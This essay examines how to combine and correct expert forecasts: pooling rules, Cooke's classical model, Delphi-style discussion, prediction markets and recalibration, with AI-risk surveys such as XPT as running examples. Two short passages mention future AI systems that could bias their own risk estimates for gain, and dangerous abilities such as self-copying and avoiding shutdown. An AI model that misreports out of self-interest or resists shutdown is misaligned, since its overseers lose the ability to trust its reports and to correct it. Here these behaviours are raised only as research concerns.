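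Pooling worked better in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that would put the median forecast at about the 84th percentile of the group. There was also weak evidence that the medians beat a rule that assumes no change, which individuals did not. The medians did not beat a rule that extends the current trend.

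The kind of question may explain part of the contrast. Many XPT questions asked for a quantity, such as a price or a test score, so some people could guess too high and others too low, and their errors would cancel. On a yes-or-no question about a trial, the outcome counts as either 0% or 100%, so all the forecasts err in the same direction.

### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose every researcher in a survey forecasts 20 points too low for the same reason, and each also makes a random error of about 20 points. A single forecast will typically be off by 28 points, the average of ten by 21, and the average of a thousand by 20. Surveying more than ten people barely reduces the error because averaging doesn't remove the 20 points they share.

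Forecasts of AI progress have had this problem of shared errors. Both groups in XPT underestimated AI on the same four tests, and surveying another thousand researchers would have done little to correct ESPAI's median forecast that AI would solve a Millennium-level problem in 2054.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, looked for shared errors in 40 panels of at least ten experts, who had estimated 586 quantities from their own fields. If the true value was high in one expert's range, it tended to be high in the others' ranges too (the average correlation was 0.39). On average, the mean of a panel's best estimates was barely closer to the truth than a randomly chosen expert's estimate, and larger panels did no better. A few enormous misses, one by a factor of about a hundred million, dominate these comparisons, so they describe the typical question poorly.

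Agreement did not guarantee accuracy either. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues about which values were plausible tended to be more accurate in panels that were accurate overall, but less accurate in poor panels. If AI researchers came to agree on a 5% risk of extinction, we would still need to know whether they were a good panel.

### Five answers, three results

Different ways of pooling forecasts can give very different results for AI risk. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%.

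A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, and converting it back to a probability gives about 3.5%.

The conversion to odds is necessary because the geometric means of the probabilities for an event and its opposite may not add up to 100%. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give the example of 1% and 99%, whose geometric mean is 9.95%. If two experts gave an event those probabilities, they would give its opposite 99% and 1%, which have the same geometric mean, so the two combined chances would add up to only about 20%.

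The table shows what happens to each result when one of the five experts changes their answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| The middle one falls from 5% to 2% | 12.6% | 2% | 2.9% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |

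If you believe that one of the five experts has the correct probability but have no idea which, your own probability should be the mean of their answers, because each expert has a one-in-five chance of being right. High answers have a large effect on the mean, and here the 50% answer contributes 10 of the 13.2 percentage points.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense if all five experts are making random errors in reading the same evidence, and are as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold. Another advantage is that if a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities, by contrast, would rise to 19.3% if the experts each updated before pooling, but to 23.4% if someone updated the pooled figure. The geometric mean's weakness is that it is sensitive to tiny numbers, and a single answer of zero, which several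 XPT participants gave, makes the whole result zero.

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the other answers are, so using it means assuming only that the middle answer is a reasonable guide. This makes it a good safeguard when some people answer carelessly. If a tenth of respondents enter 50% to mean "I don't know", their answers alone add five percentage points to the mean.

The choice of pooling rule hardly matters for clinical trials. If five doctors give a trial chances of 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 60%, the mean is 36%, the median is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 34%. The highest answer about AI is 500 times the lowest, and the highest pooled figure is almost four times the lowest. Real surveys show similar gaps. In 2023, the answers to ESPAI's extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A funder of trials can also score each rule on past results to find out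 which works best, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophe.

For a small panel of people who have all thought hard about the question, the mean is the most defensible basis for a decision, because any one of them could be right. In a survey of thousands, careless answers are a bigger problem, so the median is safer as a description of what respondents believe, though it leaves out the minority who see a high risk. The organisers should choose how to combine the answers before they see them. Otherwise they could pick whichever number they prefer.

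### Combining dates and other quantities

When experts forecast a date or a quantity, averaging the ends of their ranges can misrepresent their views. Suppose one researcher is 90% sure that an AI milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2060 and 2080. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2044 to 2056, a period that both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives about an even chance that the milestone arrives by 2032 and about an even chance that it arrives in 2060 or later, which describes their disagreement much better.

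*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports a case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The average of their best estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. Averaging the experts' full probability distributions instead gave a distribution with a median close to 200.

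Across 570 such questions, errors were typically 1.46 times as large when the researchers averaged the best estimates as when they averaged the distributions. Switching to distributions removes about 32% of the error. (The paper reports this as a 46% reduction, but 1 is 32% less than 1.46.) A survey about AI timelines can get the same benefit by asking each person for three or more points on a curve, as ESPAI does, and averaging the curves.

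### Weighting experts by their performance

The methods described so far treat all experts alike. The best-known alternative is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanic eruptions. The experts answer the real questions along with test questions from their field, chosen so that the experts don't know the answers but the analysts do or will soon learn them.

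For each question, experts give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible values into four ranges. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the true value should fall in the four ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The analysts count how often it did and calculate the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss those shares by at least as much. This probability is the expert's "statistical accuracy". Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, show that with ten test questions, counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 score 0.83, and counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1 score 0.39. They warn against giving that difference much weight, since both experts are well calibrated. An expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, whose outer limits missed the truth six times out of ten, would score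 about 0.002.

An expert could be accurate in this sense but give ranges too wide to be useful. The second score, information, therefore measures how much narrower an expert's distribution is than an even spread over all the plausible values. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. If the three experts above had information scores of 1, 1.5 and 3, their weights would be 58%, 41% and 0.4%. The third expert would get almost no weight despite having the highest information score, because poor accuracy lowers a weight far more than narrow ranges raise it.

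In the usual version, analysts give no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff, and they choose the cutoff that makes the combined forecast do best on the test questions. They then use the weights to average the experts' distributions for the real questions.

About three-quarters of the 530 experts whom Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi reviewed failed the accuracy test, with a statistical accuracy below 0.05.

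#### Evidence and critics

Weights tend to perform well on the questions used to set them, so Colson and Cooke tested them on other questions. In each of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, they calculated weights from about 80% of the test questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted forecast did better than the equally weighted one in 26 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 tries if weighting made no difference. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, and the weighted forecast did better in 42.

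On new questions, the weighted forecasts had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so both did well, but the weighted forecasts were much more informative because their ranges were narrower.

Earlier tests were less favourable. As Colson and Cooke recount, the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time from each of 14 studies, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Weighted answers were more accurate than unweighted ones in nine studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used this approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for weighting, but not when they expanded the sample to 40.

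Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test against weighting. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and half of the tosses come up heads. The two experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and that forecast is then scored against the tail that was removed. This is a real flaw in the test, but it doesn't show that weighting works.

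A stronger argument for weighting comes from a test in which Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per panel. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 42 of the 49 studies, average statistical accuracy was higher in the real panel than in the typical shuffled one. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of panels may have no lasting differences between experts for weighting to use.

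The weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but can't validate any particular set of weights. Cooke also co-wrote both of the large favourable reviews described here, so it would be good for independent teams to repeat them.

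Performance weighting also adds less than averaging distributions does. Averaging distributions instead of best estimates removed about 32% of the error, and adding performance weights raised this to 39%. Organisers who can't find good test questions for setting weights can still get most of the benefit by averaging distributions.

#### Test questions for AI risk

The classical model assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane recommend test questions on the same subject, with answers that nobody will know until shortly after the survey. Questions on a neighbouring subject with answers that already exist are a last resort.

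There are good test questions for AI capabilities and some kinds of harm. A panel forecasting AI-related crime in 2035 could be tested on next year's losses from cybercrime. For extinction, there are no test questions on the same subject. Workshop participants quoted in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) raised the same difficulty for formal models of AI risk. The catastrophes haven't happened, and records of near misses are poor.

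The classical model is also hard to apply to AI risk because analysts almost always use it for quantities, while the main questions about AI risk ask for the probability of an event. A version for probabilities exists, but Hanea and Nane say that people rarely use it and that it needs many more test questions. They also see no reason to assume that skill carries over from one kind of task to another. A couple of studies found that experts who were better at judging single quantities were worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

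Test questions about AI can also mislead because so many depend on the same advances. After two years of rapid progress, experts who always expect rapid progress would get the highest weights, even if they cannot tell a likely advance from an unlikely one. The test set should therefore include questions about areas where change may be slow, such as household robots, employment and regulation.

Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts in the hope that enough will reply, which is close to what ESPAI does. The classical model takes much more of each expert's time. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 test questions and a workshop of a day or more for up to 35 real questions. That is realistic for twenty specialists forecasting losses from AI-assisted crime. For forecasts of extinction, equal weights are the better choice until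 someone shows that skill on other questions carries over to them.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market also weights people unequally, by how much money they are willing to risk. Traders buy and sell a contract that might pay $1 if a trial succeeds and nothing if it fails. A price of 40 cents then corresponds to a forecast of roughly a 40% chance of success.

In 2026, efforts to set up prediction markets for clinical trials led to a debate about their effects. Windisch summarises the case for these markets in *Clinical Trial Prediction Markets*. They could combine knowledge scattered among many people, and investors already bet on trials indirectly by trading drug companies' shares.

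Windisch, a radiation oncology researcher, worries that betting on a trial's outcome would affect the trial through the market price. If the first five patients at one hospital did badly by chance, someone there could bet against the treatment. The price would fall, and patients elsewhere could see it and decide not to enrol. A rival company could cause the same damage by placing a large bet in a market with few traders. Windisch would allow betting on a trial only after recruitment ends, and only if the market checks traders' identities.

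Markets could work for AI benchmarks, though employees of AI companies would have the same kind of inside knowledge as hospital staff. Markets can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings, so even a trader who expected it would have no reason to buy. Distant dates are a problem even for disasters that people would survive. At 4% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in 2100 is worth about five cents today.

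### Language models as respondents

Language models can answer any number of questions at little cost. On questions about clinical trials, GPT-5 did about as well as some cancer specialists had done on other trials. The 22 specialists at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* considered using language models as simulated experts because few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity well.

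Jackson and colleagues report that some models' risk estimates correlate closely with those of human experts. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models learned from what people have written, including published estimates of AI risk. In the research they review, models were also biased toward well-documented subjects and inconsistent with one another. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, especially if future models can recognise such questions and have something to gain from the answer. Policymakers may not accept even good estimates from models.

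The averaging identity implies that a new respondent is most useful when their errors differ from everyone else's, so repeated answers from one source may add little. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had seen on a screen. Once people had practised and become accurate, averaging several answers from the same person no longer helped, because the answers were nearly identical, but averaging across different people still did. Running one language model a thousand times is probably more like asking one practised person repeatedly than asking a thousand people.

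Mixing human and model answers could also hide what the humans think. If 200 researchers give an average risk of 16% and one model answers 2% a thousand times, the overall mean is 4.3%. Survey organisers should count each model at most once and publish its answers separately. They can ask models the same short-term questions as the human panel and compare the scores once the outcomes are known, using only models whose training ended before those outcomes were known.

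## Letting experts discuss before they answer

Averaging and weighting leave each expert's answer as it was. Before combining the answers, survey organisers can also let experts hear one another's reasons and revise their answers. Health researchers mostly do this with one of three procedures, called SHELF, IDEA and Delphi.

### One round of each procedure

In an invented example, five doctors privately estimate what share of patients will still be taking a new tablet after a year. Their best estimates are 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 80%.

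In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), each doctor first writes down a range of plausible values and how likely each part of the range is. A facilitator draws each doctor's judgements as a curve and shows the curves to the group. The doctor who said 80% explains that they counted everyone who renews the prescription, while the others counted only patients who take the tablet most days. After the group has settled on one meaning and discussed the evidence, the facilitator asks them to agree on the curve that an impartial observer would draw after hearing the discussion. Doctors can accept this curve without giving up their own opinion.

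In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each doctor looks into the question and privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. The doctors then see everyone's answers without names and discuss the differences, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards, each doctor privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers average these.

In a Delphi study, the doctors fill in a questionnaire without meeting, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. A senior professor can't sway the others by rank, but the confusion about renewed prescriptions will only come out if someone writes it down. Although many Delphi studies aim for consensus, a version from the European Food Safety Authority averages the experts' final distributions instead, according to *Developing a reference protocol for structured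 expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021).

### The healthcare reference case

The same team published a shorter article, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021). A reference case is a standard set of methods that analysts follow unless they can justify doing something else. This one is for health technology assessment, which helps public bodies decide whether a treatment is worth paying for.

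A review of 16 sets of guidelines for questioning experts found few recommendations common to all of them. The shared recommendations included testing the questions on a few people first, breaking complicated quantities into simpler ones, using five to ten experts and asking them for their reasons. The guidelines did not agree on whether experts should answer alone or as a group.

The reference case recommends recruiting at least five experts with a range of views, giving them some training, and asking about things they could observe. It says analysts should get each expert's answer individually, even if a discussion follows, let experts revise their answers after feedback, and then average the experts' distributions with equal weights. Analysts should also find out why experts differ, and not adjust the answers just to bring them closer together. The article acknowledges that a group may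 have to work out an answer together when a technology is new or the quantity is abstract, and both conditions apply to AI risk.

Very little of this advice is based on tests of accuracy. Bojke and colleagues found a lack of evidence for almost every choice, so they relied mainly on nine principles, such as transparency, and on practical constraints, such as experts' limited time.

They also ran experiments with 72 students, most of them in clinical training. In one experiment, each student saw how virtual patients responded to a pill over 25 "clinic days" and then estimated how often it worked. The researchers knew what each student had seen, so they could calculate the right answer. They then showed the student an invented summary of a group's opinion and let the student revise the estimate.

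Repeated rounds should improve a group's accuracy if the least accurate people revise the most. But the researchers found no evidence that students who revised differed in accuracy from students who didn't, and their article gives this as a reason to doubt the benefits of Delphi. The full report's scientific summary is more favourable. It notes that the experiment was too small for firm conclusions and that participants revised rationally, which suggests that feedback may help.

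The experiment also didn't test how readily people follow a group that is wrong, which is the main danger of group feedback. Whenever the invented group disagreed with a student, the researchers put the group's answer nearer the truth, but real groups are sometimes wrong.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose five experts put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. After a discussion, each moves halfway toward the average, so the answers become 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The spread has halved, but the average is still 30%, so the pooled forecast will get the same score as before whether or not the event happens.

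The experts' individual Brier scores will improve by 0.015 on average, because the variance of their forecasts has fallen from 0.02 to 0.005. In a study that scored only individuals, this improvement would count as a benefit of discussion, even though the organisers could have achieved the same gain by averaging the first answers.

When experts have different evidence, discussion can make their forecasts more accurate in a way that averaging can't. Suppose two doctors think a trial is as likely to succeed as to fail, and then each reads a result that doubles the odds of success. Both now put the chance of success at 67%, so the average of their forecasts is also 67%. That is correct if they read the same result. But if they read two independent results, the combined odds are four to one, and both should say 80%. Although they already agree, the doctors can find out which forecast is right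 by telling each other what they read.

### Four months of argument in XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds during XPT, even among the most active participants and despite the rewards for persuading others. The median domain expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

Some participants later blamed the format. They had argued in written comment threads, and one, whose team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. Another participant wanted video calls, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. One reader of the full report also noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

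Smaller groups and live conversation could fix some of these problems, and the institute's next project had both.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Its 22 participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The table gives medians for each side, as published by the Forecasting Research Institute.

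| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
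| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap on catastrophe by 2100 shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. That estimate fell from 250 times the sceptical group's to 167 times.

Persuasion may explain little of even this small change. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project. The organisers had also picked people who disagreed strongly, and people picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again. A comparison group that made both forecasts without discussion would have shown how much change to expect anyway.

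Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point in the concerned side's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

The project did more to locate the disagreement than to reduce it. Both sides expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years (extinction, major falls in population or very low well-being) were fairly close. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. This may not reflect a general difference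 in how the two sides think because, as one reader pointed out, predicting a break with history requires more argument than predicting continuity.

Scientists in other fields also report mixed results from working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

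### Questions that could narrow the gap by 2030

The 22 participants also searched for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100 the most. A question about a dramatic event can be a poor crux. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who sees a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. If her 3% would stay the same whether or not the attack happened, the question about the attack has no value for that forecast.

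Even a good crux may not do much to narrow a large gap. In an invented example, the concerned side thinks a question has a 50% chance of resolving "yes". It would raise its risk estimate from 20% to 25% after a "yes" and lower it to 15% after a "no". The sceptics give "yes" a 30% chance and would move from 0.12% to 0.26% or 0.06%. If the real chance of "yes" is halfway between the two sides' forecasts, at 40%, the concerned estimate will end up at 19% on average and the sceptical one at 0.14%. The gap narrows by about one percentage point, or 5%. In general, using the halfway chance,

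expected narrowing = ½ × (difference between the two sides' chances of "yes") × (sum of the two swings)

A swing is the difference between a side's risk estimate after "yes" and after "no". Here the calculation is ½ × 0.2 × (10 + 0.2), or 1.02 points. If both sides think "yes" equally likely, the expected narrowing is zero, even if the answer would change their risk estimates a lot. A good crux must therefore be a near-term question that the two sides forecast differently and that bears on long-term risk. Near-term disagreements were hard to find in XPT, where the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators.

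In the real project, one of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated, while the concerned side would worry less if years of progress passed without them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, learning the answer was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 points.

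The two sides' other top questions mostly differed. The concerned side would learn most from questions about research on making AI systems follow human intentions, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes for both.

Participants also expected to learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have found new evidence. But if people change their minds mainly because others have, a whole community could reach agreement with little new evidence about AI.

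Interviews may be a cheaper way to find cruxes. In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of extinction. By their estimates, the average question due to resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

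### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger discussion in writing. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about, dividing 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

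The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective ones. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers, and could revise their own answers. 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

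Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to about 12%.

Saeri and colleagues report how much the experts agreed at the end but don't compare this with the first round, so the study doesn't show whether the rounds brought the experts closer together. A comparison should include only people who completed every round. If eight experts say 10% and two say 60%, and those two then drop out, the standard deviation falls from 20 points to zero and the average from 20% to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind.

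The final agreement is also hard to interpret. Besides severity, the experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it. (A supplement puts the second figure at 50%.) Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this difference comes from the scale itself. A median of 5 means that about half of the experts or more chose 5, so the rating is close to meeting the second condition, whereas a median of 3 can come from answers spread across the whole scale.

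The experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues write that the method "exposes rather than resolves" some of the remaining disagreements. They also warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and aren't tested forecasts.

The written comments did show that experts read some questions differently. One expert asked whether ratings of AI systems that work less well for some groups should count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. For example, a hospital formula that disadvantages some kidney patients may still be better than an expensive test they can't get. When rating the welfare of AI systems, some experts considered harm to the systems and others considered harm to people. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts.

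### When discussion is worth its cost

Testing their own protocol on a model of asthma diagnosis took Bojke and colleagues the equivalent of five months of full-time work by one researcher. Jackson and colleagues note that expert elicitation for AI risk models typically also needs an experienced facilitator. If everyone in the adversarial collaboration had worked their side's median hours, the project would have used about 1,200 hours. Experts could complete roughly 1,700 LEAP surveys in that time, at the typical 44 minutes each.

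The best time for discussion is before the main survey. A team could ask 30 people to answer a draft question privately, then invite the five with the highest answers and the five with the lowest to a two-hour call. If they turn out to mean different things by "catastrophe", the team can fix the question. It should then send the new version to people who weren't on the call, because those who were have heard one another's numbers.

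Discussion is also worthwhile for a small panel whose members know different things, such as virologists and AI researchers estimating the risk of an AI-assisted attack. IDEA suits such a panel better than SHELF, because the second private estimates show how much disagreement is left. In SHELF, the group has to agree on one curve, which may hide a minority that sees a much higher risk.

More debate is unlikely to produce an estimate of the chance of extinction that both sides accept. It would make more sense to find out which assumptions separate them and to publish both estimates.

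The organisers should always record each expert's private answer before anyone speaks. If the first speaker says 5%, experts who would have said 0.1% or 30% may shift toward it, and the organisers can't find out what they would have said alone. Recording the private answers also lets the organisers see who changed their answer and in which direction.

Survey organisers could test whether discussion helps. A random half of the experts would discuss the questions in small groups between their first and second answers. The other half would spend the same time thinking alone, since people may change their minds without hearing from anyone. When the questions resolve, the organisers should compare the two halves' average forecasts. Individual scores would improve on average if discussion merely moved the experts' forecasts closer together, even if the average forecast were no more accurate.

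## Correcting, reporting and using the result

Survey organisers who know that their experts were biased on earlier questions may want to correct the new answers before publishing them. This recalibration can make poor forecasts useful, but only if they contain some information besides the bias. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, recalibration could make only some of the principal investigators' forecasts useful.

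### Recalibrating the investigators' forecasts

The Brier score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Perfect recalibration would reduce the calibration error to zero and leave the other two terms unchanged. That would improve the investigators' score from 0.25 to about 0.19 (0.25 − 0.064) for positive trial results and from 0.52 to about 0.11 (0.52 − 0.406) for on-time closure.

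| | Positive result | Full recruitment | On-time closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Calibration error | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.406 |
| Score after perfect recalibration | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Score for stating these trials' actual rate every time | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The correction improves the timing forecasts far more than the forecasts of positive results, but the timing forecasts end up no better than forecasting 13.4% for every trial. (Before rounding, the two scores are 0.114 and 0.116, and the published Brier score isn't precise enough to separate them.) The investigators had almost no idea which trials would close on time, so nearly all of the corrected forecasts would be close to 13%, and a funder would probably gain little by asking for them. For positive results, the corrected score is about 0.06 better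 than the base rate's, because investigators could partly tell which trials would succeed.

Benjamin and colleagues didn't calculate these corrected scores, which are a best case because the correction is learned from the same 104 trials used to score it. Some of the calibration error in those trials is luck that wouldn't repeat. On new trials, a correction that sorted the forecasts into five groups would probably score about 0.20. With ten groups it would score about 0.23, because each group's success rate would come from only about ten trials. Lowering every forecast by 16 points, the average amount by which the investigators' forecasts were too high, would score about 0.22.

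The first trials to report may also differ from the rest. Benjamin and colleagues point out that teams may publish positive results sooner, and that slow trials may have run into trouble. If so, fewer than 43.3% of the remaining trials will succeed, and a correction learned from the first 104 will be too small.

### Bright Line Watch's correction for pessimism

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, corrects live forecasts in this way. It surveys experts on the likelihood of events that threaten democracy, such as deadly violence over an election result. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little examined 69 possible harmful events with known outcomes and an average of 254 forecasts each. The experts had given these events an average chance of about 45%, but only 22% of them happened.

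Little then fitted a smooth curve relating the experts' median forecast for an event to how often such events occurred. The curve turns a median of 50% into 14% and a median of 70% into 41%, but it hardly changes the very highest forecasts. A simple formula gives nearly the same results:

new odds = 0.16 × (old odds)^1.7

A forecast of 50% means odds of 1, which the correction lowers to 0.16, or 14%. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4, which it lowers to about 1.7, or 63%. Bright Line Watch's own curve gives 65% for the same forecast. Multiplying by 0.16 corrects the pessimism. Raising the odds to the power of 1.7 pushes forecasts further apart, which is probably needed because the median of hundreds of answers is usually too cautious.

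| | Individual forecasts | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected Brier score | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Corrected Brier score | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Little compares these scores with the 0.25 that always saying 50% would have scored. Always saying 22% would have scored 0.17, which is harder to beat. The uncorrected median only matches that score, while the corrected median is much better. The correction works because the experts knew a lot about which events were likely. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did.

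There is less evidence for medians in the middle of the range, where the correction is largest. Those counts leave 13 events with medians between 50% and 75%, and only about one of them can have happened if the total was 22%. Little also scored the correction on the events used to create it, and notes that the outcomes are almost certainly correlated.

Donald Trump's second term provides a harder test of the correction, which was derived from earlier events. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025) gives a corrected forecast of 41% that senior Justice Department officials would override normal procedures to pursue an opponent or critic of the president before 2027. Forecasters on Metaculus said 67%. The experts' uncorrected median must have been about 70%, because the correction curve turns 70% into 41%. The event had happened by August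 2026, so the correction raised the squared error from about 0.09 to 0.35.

The same report gives corrected forecasts for four events that had not happened by then. The correction lowered the chance that the government would suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) from 50% to 14%, and the chance that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act from 65% to 30%. It lowered the chance that the government would imprison US citizens abroad from 70% to 41%, and the chance that it would alter or delay economic data from 80% to 65%. If none of the four happens before the end of 2026, the five forecasts together will score 0.21 with the correction and 0.38 without it. So the correction may well improve the overall score despite its one clear failure, though five events are too few to show whether it works in general.

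Bright Line Watch doesn't correct every forecast. In July 2026 it also asked 568 experts what would happen if certain threats occurred (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). For example, if a losing candidate for governor or senator refused to concede, the experts saw a 27% chance that the winner would not be sworn in by the end of January 2027. The group thinks this is probably too high, but published it uncorrected because it had no earlier forecasts of that kind to learn from.

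### Corrections for AI forecasts

AI risk surveys are in the same position, because no question about an AI catastrophe has resolved. Applying the political scientists' correction to them would assume that experts generally exaggerate bad outcomes. It would cut ESPAI's median of 5% to about 0.1%, and the safety leaders' 25% to about 2.4%, based only on how other people had judged American politics.

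Even the direction of the bias is unclear. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, most forecasters didn't expect OpenAI to raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, partly because many doubted that AI models could give much help to people without expert training. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated such help. These are forecasts of what AI makes possible, not of attacks, but they don't support automatically correcting for pessimism.

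A correction for capability forecasts could eventually be justified, since we learn the outcomes and forecasters have often been too cautious, but the same survey shows that it is too early for one now. Four of its benchmarks had scores in percentages. Correcting the median forecast for each of these by the average error on the other three, measured in odds, raises the average miss from 10 percentage points to 12. For example, the FrontierMath forecast would rise from 40% to 49%, although the actual result was 40.7%.

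Because LEAP's panel is stable, the institute could eventually estimate a correction from one year's questions and test it on the next year's. It should adopt the correction only if the corrected forecasts are more accurate than the uncorrected ones, and check again every year, since panelists may start correcting themselves. It would also need separate corrections for different subjects, since the 2025 forecasters underestimated AI revenue but overestimated public concern about technology.

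### What to publish with the headline figure

Most people see the results of an expert survey as one number in a news story. Survey organisers can't prevent that, but they can publish enough detail for a careful reader to work out what the number means.

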